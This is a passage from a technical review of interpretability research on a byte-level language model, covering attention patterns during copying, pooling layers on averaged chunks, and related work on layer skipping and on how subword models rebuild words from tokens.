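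For each layer, let *A*(*r*, *k*) be the attention weight on source position *k* at the moment when the network predicts byte *r* of the copy. The query comes from the position just before byte *r*, since that is where the network makes the prediction. Wang and colleagues average this weight over the *N* = 10 phrases and all *H* heads in the layer (14 in BYTE-1B), and then rescale each row to add up to one over the source:

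*Ā*(*r*, *k*) = (1 / *NH*) × sum of *A*(*r*, *k*) over phrases and heads

*Ã*(*r*, *k*) = *Ā*(*r*, *k*) ÷ sum of *Ā*(*r*, *j*) over all source positions *j*

The source here includes the phrase and the separator just before it.

In the intermediate layers, attention gathers on a few source positions near the ends of words rather than forming a plain diagonal, and several successive bytes of the copy attend to the same position. This happens with the spaces removed, so the network isn't merely attending to spaces. The pattern also persisted when Wang and colleagues separated the words with spaces, vertical bars, semicolons or the word "and". They show these attention maps for layer 24, which is the sixth of the seven softmax layers if the layers follow the order of Qwen3.5.

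The table shows what the two ways of copying would look like for the word *birds* in "quietbirdscrossoceanwavesdaily". It is schematic because the published maps are averages over all ten phrases.

| Byte to predict | Latest byte of the copy | Source byte read when copying by letter | Source byte read when copying from word ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | t | b | s |
| i | b | i | s |
| r | i | r | s |
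| d | r | d | s |
| s | d | s | s |

The hidden state at the "s" of *birds* may contain the whole word, but that state alone does not determine the next letter. The network also has to track how much of the word it has copied, so that after "bir" it retrieves the "d" from its record of the word.

Which word end the network attends to affects what it can copy. The state at the "t" of *quiet* comes before *birds*, so it can't contain that word's letters. Attending to that "t" while copying *birds* could help the network keep its place in the phrase, but could not supply the remaining letters. Attending to the "s" at the end of the earlier *birds* could do both.

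### How strong is the pattern?

Wang and colleagues present the result as maps and don't report how much attention falls on word ends. Judging this by eye is unreliable when words are only five letters long. In a phrase of six such words without spaces, 17 of the 30 letters are either the last letter of a word or right next to one, so attention spread evenly over the phrase would put 57% of its weight at or next to a word end.

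A stricter score would count only attention to the six final letters. Attention spread evenly over all 30 letters would score 6/30, or 20%, and so would a perfect diagonal, because it visits each letter once. A network that always read from the last letter of the word it was copying would score 100%. Researchers could report this score for each layer and compare it with the score of an untrained copy of the network, since the earlier work on phonemes showed how misleading an assumed baseline can be. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar measure for subword models. It averages the attention to the last token of a multi-token name at the point where the copy of that name should begin.

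The rescaling also hides how much attention reaches the source. Suppose that, in one row, 6% of the attention goes to the last letter of a word, 4% to the rest of the source and 90% to the instructions. After rescaling, the last letter has a weight of 60%. Reporting the share of attention that reaches the source would show whether the pattern describes a large or small part of the layer's activity. Multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector, as Feucht and colleagues do, would also help, because a head can give a large weight to a position whose value vector is so short that it contributes almost nothing.

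Averaging over heads can also hide a layer doing two things at once. In the subword model Llama-2-7b, Feucht and colleagues found some heads that attend to the next token and others that attend to the end of the next word. When they disabled the next-token heads, the model could no longer copy random tokens but still copied English words. If half the heads of BYTE-1B followed the diagonal and half attended to word ends, the average would show both patterns faintly, and a reader might notice only the vertical bars. Separate maps for each head would settle this, as would a test on nonsense strings, which contain no words the model knows. If attention returned to the diagonal on those strings, the word-end pattern would depend on recognising words.

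The sample is also small, with only ten phrases, all made up of ordinary English words. Testing several hundred phrases and reporting the variation between them would show whether the average represents most phrases or a few striking ones.

### Is the network finding words?

In the phrases without spaces, a word ends at every fifth byte, so a network that gathered text every five bytes would produce the same map as one that recognised words. The versions with separators make this less likely, because a single space moves the word ends to every sixth byte and "and" moves them to every eighth. But in those versions the separators mark the boundaries. The decisive test would use words of different lengths with no separators, and score attention against the actual word ends of each phrase. Wang and colleagues chose words of equal length so that they could simply average the grids, which this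 test would not allow.

The test words are five bytes long, which is also the length of the shortest strings in the hashed embeddings, so the five-byte lookup at the last letter of each word covers exactly that word. At the "t" of "quiet", the lookup covers "quiet", which must occur often in the training text. One byte later, in the version without spaces, it covers "uietb", which hardly ever occurs, so its vector mostly reflects unrelated strings that share the slot. The ends of the test words are therefore probably distinctive before the first layer, and later layers may attend to them because the input there already contains a good vector for the word.

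This would still be a kind of gathering, but the lookup table would do much of it. Testing words with fewer than five or more than eight letters would remove the exact match. A more thorough check would be easy, because Wang and colleagues already trained byte models without hashing, without grouped training, and without either for their scaling experiments. Running the copying probe on those models would show how much each ingredient contributes. The effect of the wide convolution is harder to isolate because all of these models have it, so someone would have to train a new one with a narrower window.

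### From attention to cause

Researchers dispute whether attention explains a network's behaviour, but for copying this can be tested directly. The clearest precedent is *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025). In Llama-3.1-8B, they found a head that condenses each option of a multiple-choice question into the line break at its end, and a head in the next layer that reads those line breaks. Disabling either head in a shortened version of the model reduced its accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, from 66% to about 25%, the level expected from guessing. Bick and colleagues concluded that the model depends on the information gathered at the line breaks. Nobody has reported a comparable intervention for copying in BYTE-1B, although Wang and colleagues do follow the probe with a different experiment, a frozen layer intervention that runs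 some layers on pooled chunks.

The recurrent layers complicate any such test because only softmax layers produce attention maps. A Gated DeltaNet layer could in principle carry a 30-byte phrase in its matrices without any softmax layer reading the source. This seems unlikely, given results from other hybrids. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) switched off softmax attention in three hybrid models, and retrieval accuracy fell to 0%.

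The recurrent layers may still determine what the softmax layers look for. Zeng and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B, which has the same three-to-one design, a list of eight word pairs and asked for the partner of one word. They then replaced the output of three recurrent layers, the ones just before the softmax layer that performs the lookup. At the final position, they substituted the output from a prompt that asked about a different word. In 97% to 99% of cases, depending on the format of the list, the model gave the partner of that other word. If copying in BYTE-1B works similarly, the maps show where the model looks but not the computation that directs it there.

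Two interventions would supply most of the missing evidence. The first is to block softmax attention from the copy to the final letters of the source words, and then, in a separate run, to an equal number of other letters. If the network depends on word ends, blocking the final letters should raise its loss on the copied bytes much more than blocking the others. The second is activation patching with two phrases that differ in one word, such as "quietbirdscross" and "quietboatscross". The researcher would run both phrases, then replace only the keys and values that the softmax layers read at the final "s" of *birds* with those from the final "s" of *boats*. Both words end in the same letter, so the identity of that letter cannot explain any effect. If the network now predicts "o" instead of "i" after copying "quietb", it must have been reading the word from its last position.

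## How many layers can run on pooled chunks without loss?

The copying maps show where BYTE-1B attends, but not whether later layers could work with only the states that receive the attention. Wang and colleagues tested this with a frozen layer intervention, which makes some of the trained model's layers run on one averaged vector per chunk without changing the weights. Seven of the 28 layers could run this way with scores close to those of the unmodified model. This could be because those layers work on chunks, or because they contribute little to the processing of a prompt.

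### The procedure

The intervention applies to a prompt of *T* symbols. The symbols are bytes for BYTE-1B and tokens for SUBWORD-1B, the subword model with the same depth and width. To pool layers *a* to *b*:

1. Run a smaller model of the same family over the prompt and record its loss on each symbol. The small byte model has 16 layers and 207 million parameters.
2. Start a chunk at the first symbol and at every symbol whose loss reaches a threshold. Use the highest threshold that gives *T*/4 chunks, rounded up.
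3. Run the large model normally through layer *a* − 1, which leaves a hidden state *h*ᵢ at each symbol *i*.
4. Average the hidden states in each chunk *j* to get one vector, *z*ⱼ.
5. Run layers *a* to *b* on the shorter sequence of averages. Subtract *z*ⱼ from the output for chunk *j* to get Δⱼ, the update that these layers made.
6. Return to full length by adding an update to each preserved state *h*ᵢ.
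7. Run the remaining layers on the full-length sequence.

The sixth step uses the most recent chunk that is already complete:

new state at *i* = *h*ᵢ + Δⱼ, where *j* is the last chunk that ends at or before *i*

Symbols that come before the end of the first chunk keep their states unchanged.

The procedure pools only the prompt. Each symbol of the answer is its own chunk, and the average of one state is that state, so the symbol passes through every layer as usual. In layers *a* to *b*, the prompt before it is still represented by averages.

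### An example with twelve bytes

The example prompt "cats eat rat" has 12 bytes, so it gets three chunks. The losses and two-number states below are invented. With a threshold of 4 bits, chunks start at "c", "e" and "r".

| Position | Byte | Loss (bits) | Chunk | State before | Update added | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | 5.0 | 1 | (2, 0) | none | (2, 0) |
| 2 | a | 1.5 | 1 | (0, 1) | none | (0, 1) |
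| 3 | t | 1.0 | 1 | (1, 1) | none | (1, 1) |
| 4 | s | 2.0 | 1 | (1, 2) | none | (1, 2) |
| 5 | (space) | 0.5 | 1 | (1, 1) | Δ₁ = (0.5, 0) | (1.5, 1) |
| 6 | e | 4.0 | 2 | (3, 0) | Δ₁ | (3.5, 0) |
| 7 | a | 1.2 | 2 | (1, 2) | Δ₁ | (1.5, 2) |
| 8 | t | 0.3 | 2 | (2, 1) | Δ₁ | (2.5, 1) |
| 9 | (space) | 0.2 | 2 | (2, 1) | Δ₂ = (0, 2) | (2, 3) |
| 10 | r | 4.5 | 3 | (0, 3) | Δ₂ | (0, 5) |
| 11 | a | 0.8 | 3 | (1, 2) | Δ₂ | (1, 4) |
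| 12 | t | 0.6 | 3 | (2, 4) | Δ₃ = (−1, 0.5) | (1, 4.5) |

The three averages are (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 3). Suppose layers *a* to *b* turn them into (1.5, 1), (2, 3) and (0, 3.5). Each update is the new vector minus the original average.

The "e" at position 6 belongs to the second chunk but receives the update of the first. The average for "eat " includes the states at "a", "t" and the space, so Δ₂ depends on text that comes after the "e". If the text had continued "egg " instead, Δ₂ would have been different, so adding it at the "e" would reveal the next letter, which the model never had access to in training. The bytes of a chunk therefore receive an older update until the chunk is complete. At the "r", the pooled layers contribute only what they computed for "eat ", and later layers get information about the "r" itself from its preserved state.

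The boundaries still leak a little information about the next byte. The first chunk ends at position 5 only because the next byte, "e", has a high loss. This is harmless in a prompt, which the model receives whole, but it would distort a measurement of bits per byte. The rule also couldn't place boundaries during generation, because a byte's loss can't be computed until the byte is known. A threshold on entropy would solve both problems, because entropy can be computed before the byte is known.

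### What happened in the sweep

Wang and colleagues tried pooled intervals that started at layer 5, 9, 13, 17, 21 or 25 and were 3 to 23 layers long, in steps of two. No interval went past layer 27, which limited the combinations to 36 and meant the final layer always ran at full length.

They used four text tasks. In CUTE, the model spells words and inserts, deletes or swaps letters. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge contain school science questions, and MMLU is a large multiple-choice exam. Five more tasks used versions of the models that accept images. OCRBench and TextVQA require reading text in pictures, while GQA, ScienceQA-IMG and MMBench contain more general questions about pictures. The researchers expressed every score as a percentage of the unmodified model's score.

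Pooling early layers lowered BYTE-1B's scores. They began to recover when the pooled interval started at about layer 17, and with layers 21 to 27 pooled they stayed close to the baseline across tasks. SUBWORD-1B lost substantial accuracy with nearly every interval. Wang and colleagues concluded that the robustness comes from the byte model itself and that pooling is not harmless in general.

Later intervals also tend to be shorter, because an interval that starts at layer 21 can have at most seven layers, while one that starts at layer 5 can have 23. Judging the effect of depth fairly therefore requires comparing intervals of equal length. Only the three-layer intervals cover all six starting points.

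Reporting a score as a percentage of the baseline can also understate the damage to a model. BYTE-1B scores 35.6% on MMLU, where guessing among four options gives 25%, so a model that only guessed would still retain 70% of the baseline score. If BYTE-1B's score fell to 33%, it would retain 93% of the baseline score but only about 75% of its advantage over guessing, (33 − 25) ÷ (35.6 − 25).

CUTE is a much better test in this respect, because BYTE-1B gets 99.6% and guessing gets almost nothing. But success on CUTE doesn't show that the averages preserve spelling. If the layers follow the order of Qwen3.5, every fourth layer uses softmax attention, so the interval from 21 to 27 contains six recurrent layers and only one softmax layer, number 24. The softmax layers at 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 28 still work on individual bytes, so a model asked to spell "there" can fetch its letters through any of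 them.

The image tasks test the pooling of text even less. A vision encoder turns each picture into a series of vectors, and the procedure keeps each vector as a separate chunk. A typical OCRBench question, "What is written in the image?", shrinks from 29 bytes to eight chunks, but the picture that contains the answer isn't pooled.

### The cost of finding the chunks

Pooling seven layers saves less than it might seem to. These layers make up a quarter of the network, and each processes a quarter as many positions, so the saving on the prompt is

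7/28 × 3/4 = 18.75%.

This counts only multiplications by the weights, which make up most of the computation when prompts are short. But the small model has to read the whole prompt first to find the chunks. It has 0.207 billion parameters against 1.022 billion for BYTE-1B, so this adds about 20% and brings the total to roughly 101.5% of the original computation. The procedure as tested therefore saves nothing. A way of finding boundaries with less computation would restore most of the saving.

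Wang and colleagues meant the experiment to test what the representations contain, and the drawback doesn't matter for that purpose. More importantly, skipping the layers is a simpler way to save computation.

### Would skipping the layers do as well?

The procedure keeps every byte's state and adds an update to it. If every update were zero, this would be the same as skipping layers 21 to 27 on the prompt. Good scores therefore don't show that the averages are useful unless skipping those layers gives clearly worse scores. Wang and colleagues do not report that comparison, but several experiments on subword models suggest how it might turn out.

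At each symbol in a prompt, a layer can help predict the next symbol and prepare information for later positions. Only the second job matters until the last symbol of the prompt, where the answer begins. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, separated the two jobs in Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped a layer at every position up to a random point in the text and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping layers in the second half of the network had hardly any effect there, except for a few near the top, but the second-half layers were important for predicting the next token at the current position. The main results come from only ten maths problems, although the paper reports similar patterns in other Llama and Qwen models.

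In an earlier experiment, *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2024) froze the states of all previous tokens after layer *k*, so that every later layer read the states from layer *k*. Three 32-layer models answered questions about capital cities as well as normal with these states frozen for the top half of the layers. They also did as well when random vectors replaced the states in only the top 30% of the layers. A model that works with random vectors in those layers would presumably work with averages too, so its success with averages there would not be evidence about chunks.

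The tolerance varied with the model and the task. On SQuAD, where the answer is a passage in a given text, Llama2-7B matched its baseline with states frozen from layer 20, Yi-6B from layer 25, and Mistral-7B only from layer 30. On small sums, a maths model could handle freezing from layer 16, but noise only in the top 10% of its layers.

The closest thing to the missing control is a method for speeding up the reading of prompts. He, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *POP*, skip the last third of the layers for every prompt token except the last one, then use the full network for the answer. For each skipped layer they still compute the keys and values that later tokens will look up, using the state that entered the skipped part. They measured the effect of skipping more or fewer layers in Qwen3-VL-8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining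 several documents:

| Share of layers skipped on the prompt | GSM8K (%) | HotpotQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.5 | 65.5 |
| 20% | 83.1 | 65.5 |
| 25% | 82.3 | 65.8 |
| 33% | 80.2 | 63.1 |
| 40% | 80.8 | 61.7 |
| 50% | 78.5 | 34.7 |
| 60% | 38.5 | 5.5 |

The 25% row is comparable to BYTE-1B, where seven of 28 layers is also a quarter. Skipping that many layers didn't lower Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on either task, and it made prompt processing 1.25 times as fast. The pattern by depth also matches. When He and colleagues skipped the first third of the layers instead of the last, accuracy fell to 0.15% on GSM8K and to zero on HotpotQA. We would therefore expect late layers to be poolable and early ones not to be if late layers simply aren't needed to process prompts.

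Similarly, *FastKV* (2025) reports that the tokens receiving the most attention change rapidly across early layers but stay largely the same across later ones, so the later layers can drop most of the prompt with little effect on accuracy.

This doesn't settle the matter for BYTE-1B, which reads bytes, is an eighth of the size, and consists mostly of recurrent layers. *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (2026) finds that which layers are redundant depends on the architecture. The control would be easy to run, but the last prompt byte would have to go through all the layers. The skipped layers would also have to store something for each prompt byte, as keys and values in the softmax layer and as writes to the matrix in the recurrent ones. When He and colleagues left out the keys and values, the GSM8K score fell to 2%.

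The gap between pooling and skipping would then show how much the pooled averages contribute. If skipping layers 21 to 27 on the prompt reduced scores to 60% of the baseline while pooling kept them at 98%, processing the averages would account for the difference. If both gave 98%, the experiment would only have shown that the prompt can skip those layers with little loss.

### Removing layers for every symbol

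There is more work on removing layers altogether, which means the model also computes the answer without them. This is a harsher test than the frozen layer intervention, but it shows which tasks are likely to reveal damage.

In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed blocks of deep layers and then briefly trained the models to repair the damage. MMLU scores stayed flat until 45% to 55% of the layers were removed in the Llama-2 family, 35% in Mistral 7B and about 20% in Qwen models, then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. Scores on GSM8K and HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, fell with any removal. They also found that the final layer changes its input far more than its neighbours do, and advised never removing it. Wang and colleagues left the final layer at full length, so their sweep doesn't test the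 layer where pooling would probably do the most harm.

More recent work confirms that removing parts of a model lowers its multiple-choice scores less than its scores on tasks where it has to write the answer. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of a Llama model's layers and trained it further on the original model's own answers. It kept nearly 90% of its accuracy on classification tasks but only 63.4% on tasks where it had to write out a solution. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, removed individual weights instead of layers and asked the same questions in two formats. Relative to what each format could lose, accuracy fell by 0.21 when the model had to produce the answer and by 0.05 when it chose from a list. So near-baseline scores on MMLU and ARC, which are multiple choice,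 are weak evidence that a network is undamaged. CUTE and the reading tasks do require the model to produce answers, but the answers are short. Nobody has reported how BYTE-1B does under pooling when it has to write several sentences or solve a problem in steps.

Layers 21 to 27 are also not necessarily a fixed component that handles chunks, since a different way of pooling might well have given a different interval for BYTE-1B. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated about 53,000 pruned models and found that the best layers to remove depend on what replaces them. The best choice was a set of separated layers when nothing replaced them, but a single block when a simple linear map did. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) finds that the choice also changes with the data and the objective used to select the layers.

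### Why did the subword model fail?

The contrast with SUBWORD-1B is the main argument that BYTE-1B has something special. However, the two models did not face equally hard tests.

BYTE-1B and SUBWORD-1B were both pooled four symbols at a time, but those symbols cover different amounts of text. Four bytes are less than one average token, while four subword tokens cover about 4 × 4.56, or 18 bytes, the length of "quiet birds cross ". Each pooled vector therefore represented part of a word or a short word in BYTE-1B, and about three words in SUBWORD-1B. After pooling, BYTE-1B's layers had roughly the resolution that SUBWORD-1B has without pooling. An equal test would give BYTE-1B chunks of 18 bytes. Another option is to pool SUBWORD-1B only within words, much as *On the Effect of Token Merging on Pre-trained Models for Code* (2025) merges the pieces of a single identifier.

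The models were also trained differently. BYTE-1B spent the first 30% of its updates reading averages of four bytes, while SUBWORD-1B never read averages. These were averages of input vectors rather than of hidden states at layer 21, but every layer still learned to process sequences in which one position stood for four bytes. The ordinary training that followed changed the weights, so the effect may have faded. Wang and colleagues could check whether the robustness came from this grouped phase rather than from the bytes, because their scaling experiments included byte models trained without the phase and subword models trained with it. If it did, the contrast between BYTE-1B and SUBWORD-1B would provide little evidence about segmentation.

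Plain averaging is known to work badly in frozen subword models. In *Distilling Sequential Computation in Transformer Language Models*, Lan, Yang and colleagues (2026) first averaged the input vectors of similar neighbouring tokens, which often changed the model's output noticeably. They then kept the language model frozen and trained a small module to produce the merged vector. This shortened Wikipedia text by 36% on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, while perplexity rose only from 13.4 to 13.8. The module merges tokens at the input, so every layer runs on the shorter sequence and no original states bypass the merge. A subword model can evidently work with one vector for several tokens if that vector is suitable. SUBWORD-1B may therefore have failed because an average was unsuitable, not because larger units are of no use to it.

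Still, if late layers matter so little for prompts in subword models, pooling them should have been harmless in SUBWORD-1B too. The most likely cause of the failure is the last token of the prompt. Its state has to predict the start of the answer, which requires the late layers, but the intervention gives it an update computed from the average of its whole chunk. When He and colleagues skipped the late layers for the last token as well, HotpotQA scores fell from 63.1% to 11.5%, although GSM8K scores fell only from 80.2% to 77.3%. The damage may be worse for a subword model because its first token can be the entire answer, whereas a byte model predicts only the first letter from the affected state and processes the rest of the answer normally.

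The same reasoning makes BYTE-1B's result somewhat more informative than a skipping experiment would be. At the last prompt byte, the model depends on an update that the late layers computed from an average, and its scores held up. This suggests that the average of the final chunk is close enough to the state at its last byte for the late layers to make a similar update. But this evidence covers only one chunk per prompt. Exempting the last symbol from pooling in both models would show how much of the contrast comes from pooling that symbol.

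### Does it matter where the chunks begin and end?

Even if pooling beat skipping, that wouldn't connect the result to the word ends found by copying. The boundaries came from the small model's loss, and Wang and colleagues didn't check whether those boundaries match the positions where BYTE-1B concentrates its attention. Both probably fall near the edges of words, but the intervention would run just as well with boundaries anywhere else.

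A good control would move every boundary two bytes to the right. The number of chunks and nearly all their lengths would stay the same, but "cats |eat |rat" would become "cats ea|t ra|t". A drop in scores would show that the position of the boundaries matters. Chunks of exactly four bytes would be another useful comparison, but BYTE-1B might score well on them only because it trained on groups of that size.

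Where a network has no other access to the bytes, the choice of chunks does matter. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) reports that models trained with chunk-level layers do much worse with fixed-width chunks than with chunks that depend on the text. For a network that began as an ordinary byte model, the best evidence comes from Kallini, Murty and colleagues (2024), in *MrT5*. They started from ByT5, a trained byte model in which an encoder reads the input and a decoder writes the output. After one of the early encoder layers they added a gate, which gives each position a score between −30 and 0:

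score = −30 × σ(*w* · normalised hidden state + *b*)

Here σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and *w* and *b* are learned. During further training, the model adds this score to later layers' attention to the position. A score of −30 leaves the position with almost no attention, while a score of 0 has no effect. An extra term in the loss rewards low scores. After training, the model deletes every position that scores below −15, so the remaining encoder layers and the decoder process only the positions that are left.

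Kallini and colleagues found that, for the same degree of shortening, learned deletion gave lower bits per byte than random deletion, fixed-pattern deletion or pooling. On language and spelling tasks, the model was about as accurate as ByT5 with sequences up to 75% shorter. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) has since applied the same kind of gate to models that process images.

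A small test with random letters showed that the remaining positions store information from the deleted ones. The model had to copy a string but write "D" wherever "ABC" occurred. It learned to delete every "B", and also the "C" in each "ABC", but still got 99.2% of the strings completely right. The state at the "A" must have included information about the letters that followed. ByT5's encoder can do this because it reads in both directions, but in BYTE-1B only the last byte of a chunk, or a later one, could hold this information.

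This is stronger evidence of sufficiency than the frozen layer intervention, because no byte states bypass the shortened layers and the shortening begins early in the encoder rather than three-quarters of the way through the network. But the model was trained further with the gate in place, so the result shows what a byte model can learn to do, not what it was already doing. A comparable test of BYTE-1B would leave the weights unchanged and keep only the state at the last byte of each chunk from layer 21 onwards. Repeating the test with the state at a random byte of each chunk would show whether the last byte's state holds more information than those of the other bytes.

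## Do models that already have a tokenizer rebuild words inside?

Tokenizers keep common words whole but split many others, often at points unrelated to meaning. Llama-2-7b's tokenizer, for example, cuts *northeastern* into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", and *patrolling* into "pat" and "rolling". A subword model has to identify the word these pieces spell, much as a byte model does with letters. Researchers call this detokenization and have studied it with interventions that nobody has reported for BYTE-1B. Their studies therefore provide the best available evidence on how a Transformer combines the pieces of a word and whether later layers depend on the result.

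### Word vectors at the last piece

The term "detokenization" comes from Elhage and colleagues, who in 2022 found neurons in early layers that respond to words spanning several tokens. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) give the example, in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, of neurons that responded to *Libertarian*, which the tokenizer had split into "Libert" and "arian". In their own study, they compute parts of GPT-2's first attention layer from its weights, without running the model on any text. Some parts of an attention score depend on the two tokens themselves, and others on their positions. In two heads, the token that "iens" matches most strongly is "sap", which makes *sapiens*. The position parts favour nearby tokens, so together the parts direct attention to earlier tokens that are close and likely to belong with the current one. One of these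 heads also matches names, linking "Jackson" to "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael".

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked for where a model represents a whole word after combining its pieces. They took 10,000 words that Llama2-7B's tokenizer splits and made nonwords by shuffling the pieces, keeping word endings at the end. A simple classifier using the hidden state at the last piece told words from nonwords with 89% accuracy at layer 13. It reached only 61% at the second-to-last piece of longer words, which suggests that the signal depends on the word being complete and not just on pieces that often occur together.

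In another experiment, Kaplan and colleagues identified the particular word from the model's internal state. They took words that have their own token, such as *cats*, and fed them to the model in pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". They then compared the state at the last piece with the input vector of every token in the vocabulary. At layer 15, the closest vector was the original word's more than 80% of the time.

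Words without a token have no such vector to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues inserted the last piece's state into a new prompt and asked the model to repeat the word. With states from layers 5 to 7, Llama2-7B produced the right word in up to 64% of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's state produced the right word.

Kaplan and colleagues also deleted some outputs of the MLP, the step in each layer that transforms each position's state separately. After splitting words such as *eating* into "eat" and "ing", they deleted only the MLP outputs that resembled the whole word, about 5% of the total. The share of words they could read from the last piece fell from 85% to 18%, while deleting the same number of random outputs had almost no effect. When they split country names and asked the model for the capitals, its accuracy was 88%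 without deletions, 74% with random deletions and 41% with targeted ones.

### Token erasure

As the whole word becomes readable at its last token, the individual tokens become harder to read there. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear classifiers to identify the current token or a nearby one from a single hidden state in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. At most positions, the classifiers could still identify the current and previous tokens after several layers, but at the last token of a multi-token word or name, their accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers.

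This suggests a way to segment text using only hidden states. For each token, one measures how far the classifier's probability for the correct answer drops between layers 1 and 9. A sequence of *n* tokens then gets the score

erasure score = (drops inside the sequence − drops outside it) ÷ (2*n* + 1).

The drops are measured for the two tokens before each token in the sequence, plus the last token itself. *Calgary*, split into "Cal", "g" and "ary", has seven. Four are for tokens inside the word, namely "ary", "g" and "Cal" measured at "ary", and "Cal" measured at "g". The other three are for tokens before the word. If the inside drops add up to 2.4 and the outside drops to 0.3 (invented values), the score is (2.4 − 0.3) ÷ 7 = 0.3. An algorithm then divides the document into the highest-scoring sequences that don't overlap.

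The result is a poor tokenizer. From 500 Wikipedia articles, Feucht and colleagues recovered about 1,800 repeated sequences for Llama-2-7b, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or named entities. But they found fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in those articles. For Llama-3-8b, whose vocabulary is four times as large, only 5% of the recovered sequences were words or entities, and many of the others were longer phrases or bits of code. Erasure therefore does occur on average, but it doesn't reliably show where any particular boundary falls.

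The network may still have the spelling after erasure. A linear classifier can miss information stored in another form, and later positions can still read the states of the earlier pieces. Similarly, a byte model could represent the word instead of its letters at the last byte, then retrieve the letters from their original positions when it had to spell.

### Splitting words that have a token of their own

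Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced detokenization to particular parts of particular layers. They used 8,933 English words that Llama2-7B's tokenizer keeps whole, and ran each word through the model both as its usual single token and as an artificial split. The whole-word run shows what the model normally computes for the word. Their measure of success, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between the two runs:

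canonicity = (*s* · *w*) ÷ (|*s*| |*w*|)

Here *s* is the hidden state at the last piece of the split word and *w* is the hidden state at the whole-word token, both after layer 30. Canonicity is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction. Busigin and Pinter count layers from zero, so layer 1 is the second of the model's 32 layers and layer 30 is the second to last.

When a split has high canonicity, the model is more likely to continue as it would after the whole word. Among the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, its most likely next token was the same as for the whole word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth. Grammatically sensible splits do not always succeed. After "ad" and "vanced", the model continues much as it would after *advanced*, with words such as *technology*, but after "advance" and "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" began *draft*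 or *diet*.

Busigin and Pinter paired successful splits with failed ones that share a piece, to separate the contributions of attention and the MLP. In some pairs, the last piece is the same. For example, "po" + "or" gives a good version of *poor* (canonicity 0.91), while "err" + "or" gives a bad version of *error* (0.48). Any difference at the last position must then come from the first piece, and only attention can bring it there. In other pairs, the first piece is the same, so the difference starts at the last position. For example, "fo" + "lder" succeeds (0.94), while "fo" + "od" fails (0.51). There were more than 6,000 pairs of each kind.

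### Working through "po" plus "or"

Activation patching shows which part of the network carries the difference. For *poor* and *error*, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on "po", "or" and save the output of layer 1's attention at "or".
2. Run the model on "err", "or" as far as the same point.
3. Replace the attention output at "or" with the saved one.
4. Run the remaining computation normally.
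5. Compare the state at "or" after layer 30 with the state that the single token *poor* produces.

Before the patch, the "err" run ends in a state unlike that of *poor*. After it, the state aligns with *poor* rather than *error*, although the input still begins with "err". The patched vector came from one attention layer at one position, so it must have carried much of the information that distinguishes "po" from "err".

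To average over pairs, Busigin and Pinter report how much of the difference between the two runs the patch removes:

gap closed = (patched − unpatched) ÷ (successful − unpatched)

For attention in layer 1, the average similarity to the successful word is 0.44 without the patch, 0.69 with it and 0.91 in the successful run, so the patch closes 53% of the gap (0.25 of 0.47).

| | Same last piece (po+or, err+or) | Same first piece (fo+lder, fo+od) |
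|---|---|---|
| Attention output, layer 1 | 53% | 1% |
| Most effective MLP output | 28% (layer 2) | 53% (layer 1) |
| Control: patch from an unrelated word | 8% (attention) | 12% (MLP) |

Attention may still be important for *folder* despite the 1%. Both runs begin with "fo", so attention brings nearly the same vector to the last position in each, and replacing one with the other changes little. Patching can only reveal the contribution of something that differs between the runs. The MLP's 53% may partly reflect the piece "lder" by itself. The *food* run lacks that piece, so patching in the MLP's output from the *folder* run supplies information about it along with whatever the MLP made of the combination.

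The patches also change what the model predicts. With the attention patch, the model's top prediction matched the one it makes when given the successful word as a single token 27.6% of the time, up from 3.5%. The successful splits themselves matched 60.4% of the time. The effect is much stronger within words than between them. When Busigin and Pinter patched ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat", they closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure.

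### Does the MLP look words up?

The attention signal is small. Three of layer 1's heads produce most of it, and their output points only slightly towards the whole word's input vector (cosine similarity 0.053). The MLP then combines this signal with the last piece. Deleting layer 1's MLP output at the last piece's position lowers canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78.

Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the MLP retrieves words from an "inner lexicon". Busigin and Pinter disagree, because canonicity changed smoothly when they multiplied the MLP's output by factors between 0 and 4. It rose from 0.78 at zero to 0.95 at normal strength, then declined. This test doesn't settle the question, because any lookup happens before the MLP produces its output, and a word vector retrieved in one piece would also fade smoothly when scaled down. Varying the attention signal that enters the MLP would test the idea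 more directly.

### Longer words and other models

Llama2-7B needs more layers to combine more pieces, but not many more. Busigin and Pinter patched the entire state at the last piece, one layer at a time, to find the first layer where it held enough information to close 80% of the gap. This was layer 2 for words in two pieces and layer 6 for words in six. The third piece added about three layers, and each later piece added less than one.

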